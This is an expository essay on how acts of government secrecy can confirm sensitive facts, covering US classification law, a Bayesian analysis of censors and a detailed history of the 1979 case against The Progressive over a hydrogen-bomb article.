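# How Government Secrecy Can Confirm What Is Sensitive

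## Government secrecy and what an act of suppression can reveal

Governments keep some information from the public, mostly to protect military plans, intelligence sources and weapon designs. Officials do this by classifying documents, cutting passages before release, declining to answer questions and, occasionally, asking a court to stop a publication. Outsiders can often see these actions and draw conclusions from them. A reader who finds one blacked-out sentence in an otherwise dull report has some reason to think the sentence mattered to someone. *Confirmation by suppression* occurs when an outsider learns that something is true, important or located in a certain place because someone acted to hide it.

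How much an act of suppression reveals depends mostly on what the outsider already believed and on how selective the officials are. Many of the best-known cases are American and depend on a few features of US secrecy law.

### How the United States classifies information

The general classification system rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. An official may mark information Confidential if they reasonably expect its unauthorized release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the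 damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt.

Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written delegated authority may make the first decision to classify information. Far more people apply those decisions. Someone who summarizes a secret report copies its markings onto the summary, and someone who writes about a sensitive subject consults a classification guide, which lists by topic what is classified and at what level. Information normally stays classified for ten years, but an official can set a period of up to 25. A few things, such as the identity of a human source, can stay classified longer.

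Nuclear-weapon information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which classes it as Restricted Data. The federal regulation *10 C.F.R. Part 1045* (1997) defines this category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Unlike the executive order, this definition does not require that the government own, produce or control the information, or that an official decide to classify it. Such data are secret from the moment they exist, whoever thought of them, so lawyers call them "born secret". Officials at the Department of Energy still decide what belongs in the category, and the 1997 rules had them presume that basic physics, among other subjects,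 does not.

Leaked information stays classified, even after a newspaper prints it, until an authorized official decides that it no longer needs protection. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for staff with new security clearances, tells employees that they may not comment at all on classified information that appears in the press: "The fact that classified information is in the public domain is itself classified". Members of the public can request a declassification review and appeal if an agency refuses. In August 2026 the final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

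Classification binds people who hold clearances. To stop anyone else from publishing, the government needs a prior restraint, a legal order blocking publication in advance. In *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on the structure of state secrets, Pozen (2010) notes that the government has little authority to keep the press from publishing what it finds out, and suits such as the one in 1979 over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb are rare. Outsiders may never see a classification marking, but a government that goes to court has to identify what it wants to stop, at least to a judge and a publisher.

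### What an outsider can learn

Suppose a physicist publishes a conjecture about how a secret device works, and an official telephones the journal to ask for its withdrawal. The request gives the physicist evidence that the conjecture is true, because someone in a position to know wanted it out of print. This is why the Energy Department's rule of silence makes sense, because an employee who dismissed false stories but went quiet about true ones would show readers which were true.

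An outsider may instead learn that something matters. The fact itself can be public and long established, as when an agency pulls an old technical table from a library shelf. The removal reveals that officials think the table is worth hiding. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is very valuable and put more effort into it. A similar worry seems to lie behind the Obama administration's 2009 executive order, which lets an agency classify a document again after releasing it only if, among other conditions, it can get the information back "without bringing undue attention" to it.

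Suppression can also reveal where sensitive material is. A cut in the fourteenth chapter of a twenty-chapter manual may give a reader no idea what the missing passage contained, but it saves them from searching the other nineteen chapters. This can be more useful than a confirmed fact to someone who can investigate and only lacks a place to start.

Lastly, an outsider may learn that a secret exists. This is the subject of Pozen's article, which borrows its main distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's 1988 book *Legal Secrets*. In his example, an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what the boss said there. That is a shallow secret. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the secret is deep. The difference matters in practice because only the target of a shallow secret can decide whether to go looking for it.

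Pozen turns this pair into a scale. A state secret is deeper when fewer people know it exists, when those people are all of one kind (all from one agency, say), when they know less about it, and when they find out later. One of the article's examples is an invented CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. While nobody outside a small circle suspects anything, the prime minister's guards have no lead to investigate. Then a newspaper reports that the United States is considering covert action against a foreign leader, without naming the action or the leader. The report reveals only that the plot exists, but thousands of people can now pool what they know, list the likely methods and targets, and narrow them down.

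An act of suppression that outsiders can see makes a secret shallower. If the secret was already shallow, this does no harm. Everyone assumes that the United States keeps the names of its undercover agents in classified files, so marking another such file as classified reveals nothing new. If the secret was deep, the visible act may cause the worst of the damage. A provision of the executive order fits this case, allowing an official to leave the usual markings off a document if the markings would themselves reveal something classified.

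It is not always obvious which secret an act has exposed. Pozen's example is the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Anyone could have predicted that a country at war was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have predicted that one was nuclear, so the project was a shallow secret under the first description and a deep secret under the second. The same distinction applies to confirmation. A visible effort to hide wartime weapons research would have confirmed what everybody assumed, while a visible effort to hide papers on uranium would have revealed much more, but only to readers who already considered uranium a possibility.

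### Effects that resemble it

Publicity is different from confirmation, though people often confuse the two. Suppressing something can make many more people look at it, whether or not they learn that it is true. This is often called the Streisand effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The ban may also have persuaded some readers that Wright knew real secrets, but the sales are not proof of this, because curiosity alone could explain them.

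Bostrom's term *attention hazard* is narrower than publicity. It covers cases where merely drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases risk, even if the ideas are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, most of them ineffective, so anyone who points to a small, promising subset shortens an adversary's search. In the same passage, Bostrom's remarks on clumsy suppression mix two effects that are better kept apart. The adversary infers value from the concealment, which is confirmation, and a censored book "often becomes more widely read", which is publicity. A fact read by a million people who can't use it creates very little hazard, but the hazard is serious if one well-equipped laboratory drops eleven of its twelve lines of inquiry because of something it saw an agency withdraw, even though no newspaper will report it.

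The *mosaic theory* describes a different route to a secret, in which someone combines individually harmless pieces of information to learn something that none of them shows alone. Intelligence services work this way, and the executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a sensitive connection that the items do not. In *The Mosaic Theory*, the civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) accepts the idea as a description but observes that it is usually used as an argument for secrecy. Pozen adds that this argument has no limiting principle, since almost any fact could be a piece of something. A mosaic is made from information that somebody released, whereas in confirmation by suppression the withholding itself is informative. An analyst can use both by considering a refusal alongside a budget line and a job advertisement.

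Proof that something is possible can also prompt outsiders to attempt it. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb gives useful information to anyone who wants to build one, because they then know it can be done. That information comes from the demonstration, whether or not the builder hides anything afterwards. Secrecy can have a similar effect when a government classifies a line of research that outsiders had thought hopeless. Even without seeing a demonstration, they may conclude that someone has found the research can succeed.

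### How much an act of suppression proves

A way to measure the effect comes from elementary probability. Call an item *right* if it is true and important. Before the censor does anything, the outsider gives some probability to its being right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, yields the probability afterwards:

P(right | suppressed) = P(suppressed | right) × P(right) ÷ P(suppressed)

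The vertical bar means "given that". The same line holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing the first line by the second removes P(suppressed), which nobody knows how to estimate, and leaves a relation between odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the item is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The likelihood ratio, P(suppressed | right) divided by P(suppressed | wrong), is how many times as likely suppression is if the item is true and important than if it is not.

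Suppose a secret has eight possible explanations, all equally likely to an outsider, and only one is right. Each starts with a probability of 12.5%. Suppose also that a censor suppresses 90% of articles that put forward the right explanation and 10% of those that put forward a wrong one. Of 800 articles spread evenly over the eight explanations, 100 are right and 700 are wrong, so the censor suppresses 90 right ones and 70 wrong ones. The probability that a suppressed article is right is therefore 90 out of 160, or about 56%.

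A less accurate censor might still suppress the right explanation 90% of the time but also suppress 45% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio then falls to 2, and the outsider's probability reaches only about 22%. If the censor suppresses right and wrong explanations at the same rate, whatever that rate is, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 12.5%.

Letting an article pass is also informative. The careful censor passes 10 of the 100 right articles and 630 of the 700 wrong ones, so an explanation that gets through has about a 1.6% chance of being right, and the outsider can nearly rule it out. With the clumsy censor the chance is about 2.5%, which is hardly better for the censor. Clumsiness makes a suppression much less informative but a pass only slightly less so, because both censors seldom let a right article through.

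The effect grows when outsiders can watch the censor deal with several explanations. Suppose eight authors each submit an article on a different explanation, and the careful censor rules on each independently and stops exactly one. The probability that the stopped article is the right one is then about 92%, because the seven approvals are also evidence. With these rates, the censor will stop only the right article about 43% of the time.

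How much an act of suppression confirms depends on what the outsider already believed, so the same act can confirm a great deal to a specialist and almost nothing to the public. With the careful censor, an expert who already thought an explanation as likely as not ends up at 90%, while a layman who gave it a 1% chance ends up at about 8%. Suppression also confirms little about what Pozen calls open secrets, which everybody knows and no official will acknowledge, because a person who is already 95% sure moves only to just over 99%.

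The calculation also assumes that the right answer is on the outsider's list and that the outsider knows the censor's habits. Either assumption could be wrong. If there is an even chance that the truth is a ninth explanation nobody has thought of, each listed explanation starts at 6.25%, and suppression by the careful censor raises it only to 37.5%. An outsider who thinks the censor is equally likely to be careful or clumsy gets to about 32%. Real outsiders will know these rates only roughly, and the exact percentages matter less than the direction of each effect.

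### The price of hiding the signal

Put side by side, the three censors show what it costs to reveal less. Each one stops 90 of the 100 right articles.

| Share of wrong articles the censor stops | Likelihood ratio | Chance an article is right if stopped | Chance it is right if passed | Harmless articles lost, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 56% | 1.6% | 70 |
| 45% | 2 | 22% | 2.5% | 315 |
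| 90% | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 630 |

The more precisely a censor targets dangerous articles, the fewer harmless ones are suppressed, but the more each suppression reveals. To make suppression reveal nothing, the censor has to stop harmless articles at the same rate as dangerous ones, which here means stopping 630 harmless articles. The censor could also make the rates equal by stopping only 10% of both, but then the secret would be published nine times out of ten. Designers of AI systems that refuse hazardous requests face the same tradeoff, and refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

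American rules move the ratio in both directions. Markings are more informative because officials are told to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt. The bans on classifying things to hide law-breaking or spare an agency embarrassment have the same effect, to the extent that officials obey them. Other rules make markings less informative by requiring provisional protection. An outsider who saw a provisional marking would learn only that someone had been cautious. The 1997 nuclear regulations had employees protect a doubtful item as Confidential Restricted Data for up to 90 days while the U.S. Department of Energy decided, and the department instructs staff to guard an unreviewed document at the highest level it might need.

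Under the 1997 regulations, officials deciding whether to classify nuclear information also had to consider whether it was so widely known that classifying it "would cast doubt on the credibility of the classification system". Credibility matters within the system because staff who see plainly harmless information marked Secret may stop taking the marking seriously. But a marking is credible when officials put it on sensitive things and seldom on others, which gives it a high likelihood ratio and makes it strong evidence of sensitivity. A spy who can see what is marked can use the same evidence, so making the marking more trustworthy to staff also makes it more useful to the spy.

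A government might try to avoid this dilemma by hiding the suppression itself. This is deep secrecy, and Pozen grants that it has real uses, because some operations would fail if outsiders even suspected they existed. Even a minor disclosure about a deep secret can be revealing, so total silence does deprive an adversary of something. But Pozen objects to deep secrecy mainly because of its consequences. Outsiders cannot correct a mistake that they do not know officials are making. People who discover a deep secret tend to feel more cheated than people who knew all along that something was being withheld. Insiders with objections have fewer places to take them, which may make leaks more likely. Pozen's example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who exposed the Bush administration's secret surveillance program by telephoning the *New York Times*. Pozen admits that the argument is theoretical,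 because researchers cannot compare the deep secrets that came out with the ones that never did. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that deep secrecy is an easy solution, particularly for a secret that many people have to share.

### Whether the effect has to be unintended

Confirmation by suppression could be deliberate as well as accidental. In a hypothetical case, an agency discovers a dangerous fault in a type of valve common in chemical plants. It wants the few hundred engineers who maintain these valves to replace them, but it does not want to publish instructions for saboteurs. So it removes one of the forty manuals on its public website without comment, expecting the engineers to notice which one is missing.

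The engineers do notice, and they replace the valves. They have learned that something matters, and roughly where it is, because someone acted to hide it. That meets the definition, even though the agency got what it wanted. An engineer who thinks the agency would pull the manual 90% of the time if the valve were faulty and 10% of the time otherwise has a likelihood ratio of 9, whatever the agency intended. The definition therefore should not include the word "unintended."

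In Stalin's Soviet Union, as Pozen recounts from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, everyone knew that certain acts could get a person sent to a labour camp, though no legal code listed them. The Communist Party needed people to know so that they would be afraid, but it also needed the prohibitions to stay unacknowledged so that nobody could criticize them.

Intention does matter to how far an outsider should trust the signal, because an agency that can hint can also bluff, for example by pulling the manual for a sound valve. A hint therefore works only on people who have grounds to rule out a bluff. In the example of the eight explanations, suppose an outsider thinks the censor is equally likely to be sincere, with the 90% and 10% rates from before, or to be planting decoys, with the two rates swapped. Suppression is then as probable for a wrong explanation as for the right one, and the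 outsider is back at 12.5%.

The agency also cannot control who notices the missing manual, since a saboteur with the same training as the engineers sees the same thirty-nine manuals. The scheme is safe only if the engineers start out with better guesses than the saboteurs, so that one missing manual is enough for the engineers but not for the saboteurs. The agency may have no good way to check that. Outsiders can't easily find out afterwards whether the omission was a mistake or a deliberate hint, because an agency that hints on purpose has good reason to deny it.

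## The 1979 case against The Progressive

In the spring of 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb. *Scientific American* was already printing it. *User:HowardMorland/Sandbox-7*, Morland's unfinished encyclopedia draft, says the magazine stopped its presses, changed the article, and recalled and burned 3,000 copies. *H-Bomb "Secret" Explodes*, a short online note on civil liberties history, says officials seized and burned the copies themselves on 31 March. Newspapers paid little attention. Because the publisher cooperated, the commission did not have to explain its objection in court, and outsiders could tell little more than that Bethe had written something it disliked.

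In 1979 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons program, tried to stop another article on the hydrogen bomb. This time the publisher refused, and the testimony for suppression that most impressed the judge came from Bethe.

### An article from open sources

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a freelance writer and former air force captain with a degree in economics and five undergraduate courses in science. He opposed nuclear weapons and wanted a diagram and a model of a hydrogen bomb for his lectures, with each part labelled by the company that made it. Morland (1999) recalls in *The Holocaust Bomb* that he began before he knew the information was secret. He then read in a book by a former weapons laboratory director that the central design idea had never become public. He was sceptical, so he collected encyclopedia articles and noticed that their explanations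 disagreed. He reasoned that at least one might be right. Bethe had written one of the articles, and Edward Teller, another of the bomb's designers, had written a second. The texts were vague and the captions misleading, but the drawings turned out to be close to the truth. He filled in the rest in a few months.

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned an article from Howard Morland in 1978. He read, toured weapons plants and interviewed officials with the Department of Energy's permission. According to his encyclopedia draft, he had a congressman send the department some questions about plutonium production that October, and the department classified them. Anyone who heard about this could guess either that one of the questions came close to a secret or merely that officials classified everything on the subject.

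In February 1979, before the government had said anything, managing editor Samuel Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre that does not design weapons. In *Born Secret*, their later book about the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall that some of Morland's ideas had never occurred to them but seemed plausible, and that the draft also contained serious technical errors. They could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon, or even one that would work.

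Another draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, through a student. Rathjens had challenged his students for years to come up with a workable design, and none had managed it. He telephoned the magazine to urge it not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the department. Morland later joked that he had apparently passed the Rathjens challenge. The objection did give the editors some evidence that the article was good, but it was weak evidence, because Rathjens was partly worried that publication would make the bomb seem less mysterious, and even a flawed article could do that.

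### The request to check the facts

On 27 February the magazine delivered the finished article to the department with a letter from Day. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the ruling that later stopped publication, Day described the contents as technical information on the design and manufacture of hydrogen weapons and asked the department to verify its accuracy.

Any direct answer about the article would have helped a bomb designer, either by confirming that it was accurate or by identifying its mistakes. The department could have declined to comment, following a precept that DeVolpi and colleagues say was already well established, but it chose to object.

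On 1 March Lynn Coleman, the department's general counsel, telephoned Day and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and give other nations an advantage. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defence programs, met them and described the material as Secret Restricted Data.

The Restricted Data label alone was weak evidence that Morland was right, because it covers everything about the design of atomic weapons. Morland points out that the department could have applied it to his article even if he had got everything wrong. Coleman's warning about other nations was stronger evidence, because a wrong design would hardly help them. From then on the editors had good reason to think Morland had got something important right, but hardly anyone else knew of the conversation.

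Sewell also offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the magazine could print the article. If the editors had agreed, they would have had both Morland's draft and the government's revision, and could have found the sensitive passages by comparing the two. The editors of *Scientific American* were presumably in that position in 1950. Readers would have seen only the revision, which would have suited the government as long as nobody circulated the draft, but by some accounts more than a dozen people had already seen one. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article unless a court promptly stopped it.

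### The suit and the public affidavits

The government sued on 8 March. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order the next day. Morland and Knoll both say Warren had not read the article, Knoll in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, an essay in the magazine's November issue. Warren said he would think long and hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", the Ugandan dictator. That night a television newsreader told the country that the article contained instructions for building a hydrogen bomb in a garage.

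An article for a magazine with a circulation of about 40,000 had become national news. This was an attention effect, because most of the new audience learned only that the article existed. Morland complains that people who never read it still think he published instructions for building a bomb.

The suit was also some evidence that the article was right, but how strong that evidence was depended on the government's other possible motives for suing. When James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, phoned newspaper editors on 10 March, one asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or because of the article itself. Schlesinger replied, "Both. Either would be sufficient." A government that wanted a precedent might sue over a harmless article on a frightening subject, and DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that wanting a precedent was part of the motive. To an outsider who shared that suspicion,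 the suit alone would not have confirmed much.

The government's sworn statements confirmed far more. The magazine printed excerpts from them that May as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Harold Brown, the defence secretary and a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, swore that the secret parts of the article described "correctly, in general, the basic principles" of a thermonuclear weapon. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant to the government, swore that Morland had gone far beyond any earlier publication in identifying the particular design used in the American stockpile. Bethe swore that the article had technical errors but correctly described the essential design and operation. The directors of both weapons laboratories volunteered that the article contained the idea behind the first successful hydrogen bombs, a claim Morland had not made. According to another affidavit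 in the excerpts, the basic secret was in eleven lines of the manuscript.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much more Brown's affidavit could reveal than the lawsuit itself. Suppose a physicist who has seen a draft gives it a 20% chance of being right, and a government looking for a precedent would sue over a right article 90% of the time and a wrong one 45% of the time. News of the suit would then raise the physicist's estimate to about 33%. If a defence secretary with Brown's background would swear to the article's accuracy 95% of the time when it was right and 2% of the time when it was wrong, his affidavit alone would raise the estimate from 20% to about 92%.

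In February the Argonne physicists could not say how close Morland had come, but now they could. They call Rosengren's affidavit a "veritable Rosetta stone" and point out that it was useful even to a foreign scientist who had never seen the article, because it revealed that someone could work out the design from Morland's sources.

One of the four, Theodore Postol, found that he had supplied part of the confirmation. He had written a statement for the defence arguing that the ideas were already public. Earl Munson, the magazine's lawyer, expected the government to censor it, so he split it into a short affidavit with a list of references and a longer one with the technical argument. The government classified the long one but left the list of references public, page numbers included, even though Munson pointed out the inconsistency. It later released a censored version of the long affidavit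 in which only the page numbers were missing from the references, so anyone who compared the two lists could see which pages the government considered sensitive.

On the flight home Postol read the government's affidavits carefully for the first time. His own public statement tied Morland's ideas to the drawing in Teller's encyclopedia article, and Rosengren's tied them to the American stockpile. A physicist who read both statements could connect the drawing to the stockpile without seeing Morland's article. Postol had Munson warn the government's lawyer, and he also woke John Griffin, the department's director of classification, at midnight. Griffin showed no interest in getting the documents back, and the *Washington Post* soon printed them.

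It is unclear why officials gave away so much. DeVolpi and colleagues consider exaggeration, carelessness and a deliberate attempt to win in court. Vouching more firmly for the article's accuracy made its publication more dangerous, which strengthened the case for stopping it. This was a poor plan because it could work only if the government won and no copies were already circulating, but the law pushed officials towards it. American courts start from a heavy presumption against prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, over a secret history of the Vietnam War, the government lost partly because it could not prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 its lawyers could hardly prove such harm without arguing that Morland was right.

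The government could have made that argument in camera, before only the judge and people with clearances. DeVolpi and colleagues suggest that the public version should have conceded only that the article described some principles correctly and others incorrectly. Because the restriction on a magazine's freedom was a public matter, the government would then have had to ask the press to take its case almost entirely on trust.

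### The injunction and the judge's finding

On 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication until the case was over. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He worried that the article would let a medium-sized country skip approaches that don't work, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a large team of scientists. He recalled that a French team in the 1930s had overlooked an elementary idea about chain reactions, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

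In his more detailed published findings, he wrote that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none of them correctly described the type used in American weapons. Readers could take this as official word that the public sources were all wrong or incomplete, and those with a copy of the article could also take it as an endorsement of Morland's account over all the others.

Neither reader should have given the judge's endorsement much extra weight, though, because it repeated the consultant's testimony. Rosengren, the consultant, had sworn that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature, and Judge Warren's finding uses those words in a nearly identical sentence.

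Before the injunction took effect, Warren had offered both sides a last chance to settle, at the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists. The federation, a group active in arms policy, had urged the magazine not to publish and argued that such conflicts were better resolved away from "the glare of a judicial spotlight". Warren proposed a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a senior lawyer, but no settlement resulted. The federation also expected the problem to come up again, for example with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. It thought such work might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

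### What the closed court knew

By then the court was hearing much of the argument in closed session. The government issued 45 special clearances to defence lawyers, typists and expert witnesses, and 23 more to court personnel, including four judges. Morland, Knoll and Day refused clearances because they would have had to accept permanent limits on what they could say. Their lawyers attended the closed hearings without them and could not tell them what was said.

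The defence's lawyers heard a better account of the secret than the one in Morland's article. In one filing, the government's attorneys called their own secret submissions more sensitive than the defence's, because they gave "official confirmation of certain concepts" and described them in more detail and more accurately. When the case ended, the attorneys told the court that some of this material was more sensitive than the article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* in the *Washington Post* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979). The government had submitted this fuller account to keep the article from the public, and as many as 68 newly cleared people might see it.

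Part of the sealed record came out in censored form after September 1979. Griffin's earliest affidavit, dated 8 March, marks 36 paragraphs of Morland's manuscript as containing Secret Restricted Data. An accompanying list gives the kind of secret in each. One kind appears twelve times, another nine times and a third five times, while several others appear once. The censors removed the kind of secret for eleven of the paragraphs, and it was still missing when Morland wrote about it two decades later. Although he had written these paragraphs himself, he says of them, "I can't tell what the government thinks is secret about it."

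The list showed where the sensitive material was much more precisely than anything officials had said in public. By the time outsiders could read it, the article was in print, so they could compare the two and see which paragraphs mattered and roughly why. For eleven paragraphs, they knew only that something sensitive was there. They could also tell which passages Griffin had seen no reason to mark.

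A second set of papers shows how the government corrected the defence. On 21 March Munson filed a brief naming three ideas that, "as near as we can tell", the government considered secret. He had guessed them from the case so far. Griffin answered the next day with a long affidavit, about 3,000 words of which are still blank, and on 23 March Munson questioned him about it in a closed hearing. Six weeks later Munson attached a heavily censored transcript of the hearing to another affidavit. After the case ended, the censors released enough of this material for a reader to work out what Griffin had done. He had merged two of Munson's ideas, which were wrong as stated, into one that was correct enough for the government to defend, and added another that Munson had assumed was not secret.

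Griffin had little choice, since the court would have ruled on the wrong question if the two sides had gone on arguing about the wrong three ideas. But a correction reveals more than a refusal does, because anyone who sees both the guess and the correction learns which parts of the guess were mistaken and what should replace them. In March only people with clearances could see both, but later anyone could.

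Morland learned of his own mistake in the same way. After the government dropped the case, he read the last appeal brief his lawyers had filed. They argued that two of the three ideas were already public, and that even if the third was secret, he had not revealed it, because he had described it incorrectly. On the next page, they explained what he should have written. They knew this from the closed part of the case, where his errors had become a main subject without his knowledge. Embarrassed, he published a page of errata in the December 1979 issue. He reckons he got two and a half of the three ideas right.

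The government's lawsuit to suppress a partly wrong article enabled the author to print a correction. He might have caught the mistake eventually, since other people were working from the same sources, but he credits the brief for the correction.

The closed argument over Morland's errors continued into June. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore National Laboratory and the defence's strongest witness, swore that no American weapon he knew of worked the way Morland described. Rosengren and a colleague, William Grayson, replied in a long affidavit. The public version is almost entirely blank between the fifth and twenty-seventh paragraphs, a gap of about 2,000 words by Morland's estimate. The text resumes by defining the real secret as "the combination of the concepts discussed above". The censors had removed the concepts, but this definition still revealed that no single one of them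 was the secret.

### How the case collapsed

Warren had ordered Morland to name the last known recipient of every copy of the manuscript, and Morland reluctantly did. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then visited his friends and fellow activists. One of them, Jim Albertini in Honolulu, invited the agents to talk in the lobby of his office, and apparently invited reporters too. The FBI decided to leave him alone because he seemed to want a public forum. Albertini had the manuscript at a typesetter's when the case ended. Another copy turned up in Australia, where the department persuaded the government to confiscate it. Knoll says that two American officials flew out to investigate. These efforts drew attention to the surviving copies but revealed nothing new about their contents.

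Meanwhile, other people were repeating Morland's research. In late April and early May, Joe Manning, a reporter on the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, wrote stories about the hydrogen bomb from material he said he had found on library shelves. Unnamed sources told Babcock and O'Toole that Manning had repeated some of Morland's mistakes, which they took as a sign of a leak. Manning's editor said that the two men had used the same public material. The sources' remark was indiscreet, because anyone with both men's work could now look for errors in the points the two accounts shared.

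The Argonne physicists had written to Senator John Glenn, complaining that the government had confirmed the article in its own public affidavits. Glenn's committee forwarded the letter to the department for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper, printed the letter in June in defiance of a court order. Seven newspapers eventually published it, according to Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry on the case, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

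Classifying this letter was an ambiguous signal. The physicists had set out the chain from the encyclopedia through Morland to the stockpile, and they accept that this could have been a genuine reason to classify it. But they had also accused the department of breaking its own rules, which gave officials a reason to suppress the letter whether or not it was sensitive. When the department's security chief told reporters that he could not explain the decision because they lacked clearances, many people concluded that he was hiding an embarrassment. The department's bad reputation may therefore have helped slightly to protect the secret.

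In June Warren refused to lift the injunction, and his opinion was so secret that the defendants could not read it. By September the government's case was weak. The defence had found a 1956 weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake. Knoll says that the government admitted to scores of such mistakes and conceded that two of the three ideas were public. Three appeal judges in Chicago heard the case on 13 September.

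Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, then ran a hydrogen bomb design contest as a hobby. Contestants worked from public information, and Hansen sent their designs to the department for clearance. The first design that the department classified would win, so the contest treated classification as confirmation that a design was workable. This test was unreliable, however, because Restricted Data was such a broad category. If the department had classified every design, the first one it received would have won whether or not it was workable.

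Without having seen Morland's article, Hansen wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy to show how much an amateur could deduce and to ask why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists for saying too much. The department classified the letter and on 15 September obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, which had planned to print it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, a small paper run by striking newspaper workers, printed it in full. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it was dropping the case. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and Morland's article appeared unchanged in the November issue.

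The Justice Department said it was dropping the case because a Madison newspaper had published Restricted Data about thermonuclear weapons. That statement gave credibility to Hansen's letter, as the department had earlier given credibility to Morland's article. Within days an official source told the *Post* that sections of the letter closely resembled the government's secret briefs. Two of the Argonne physicists, who had clearances, compared the documents and found no such resemblance. Readers of the *Post* couldn't make the comparison, but someone in the government had told them that an amateur's letter read like the official account. The Justice Department investigated possible leaks and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

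### What was public before the suit

Bethe and the government's other experts believed the article went beyond anything in print. Kidder and the defence's other witnesses believed any competent physicist could have reached the same ideas from published sources. Bethe and Kidder debated this in ten letters between April and the summer of 1979. The defence's lawyers saw some of the letters, but the public did not know of them until Kidder told Morland about them in 1999. Morland (2002) published them in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* after Kidder had the secret ones declassified.

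Much of Kidder's evidence came from civilian research on fusion energy, which overlapped with weapons work. In 1976 a visiting Soviet physicist openly described to American laboratories something that the United States classified. Officials in Washington then telephoned the laboratories to ask them to keep the talk quiet, and the magazine *Science* reported the calls. Kidder thought such articles would especially interest a foreign weapons program because they contained material "stated to be classified". If he was right, the attempt to suppress the talk had pointed to part of the secret three years before the lawsuit. A West German researcher had also told Kidder that he understood a certain approach to be secret in the United States, and asked whether his own group should concentrate on it or avoid it. Kidder said he could not comment and advised studying the whole field without prejudice.

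Bethe considered the documents one at a time and found little in them. He thought a foreign reader would have to be "very astute" to put two of the articles together, and that the most creative scientists seldom read such magazines. He also pointed to France, which had good physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb but took about ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a thermonuclear test. He worried more about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose competent scientists might not be quite good enough to find the main idea alone, because Morland would be serving it to them "on a platter".

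Kidder answered that a government that seriously wanted the bomb would appoint a team to search the literature systematically, and the team would see the articles side by side. He argued that if other nations would look for the secret only haphazardly, it could not be as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn. France's delay, he added, might have had other causes. Bethe agreed that their disagreement came from whether to judge the documents separately or together.

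Kidder seems to have made the stronger case in this exchange. The defence's lawyers listed more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the three ideas. Morland had put the ideas together with very little training in physics, although he had tours and interviews that Bethe thought no South African or Argentine would get. Kidder and Bethe both already knew the answer, which made it hard for them to judge what an outsider could deduce.

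But having an idea is different from knowing that it is right. The Argonne physicists signed an affidavit saying that competent scientists could probably reach conclusions like Morland's from public documents. In their letter to Glenn, they also maintained that nobody could have deduced from public information that he had described actual American weapons. The best estimate from these two claims is that in the spring of 1979 the suit revealed very few new ideas but made it much more certain that Morland had described real weapons. The censored court papers that came out that autumn also added some content, including the correction to Morland's mistake.

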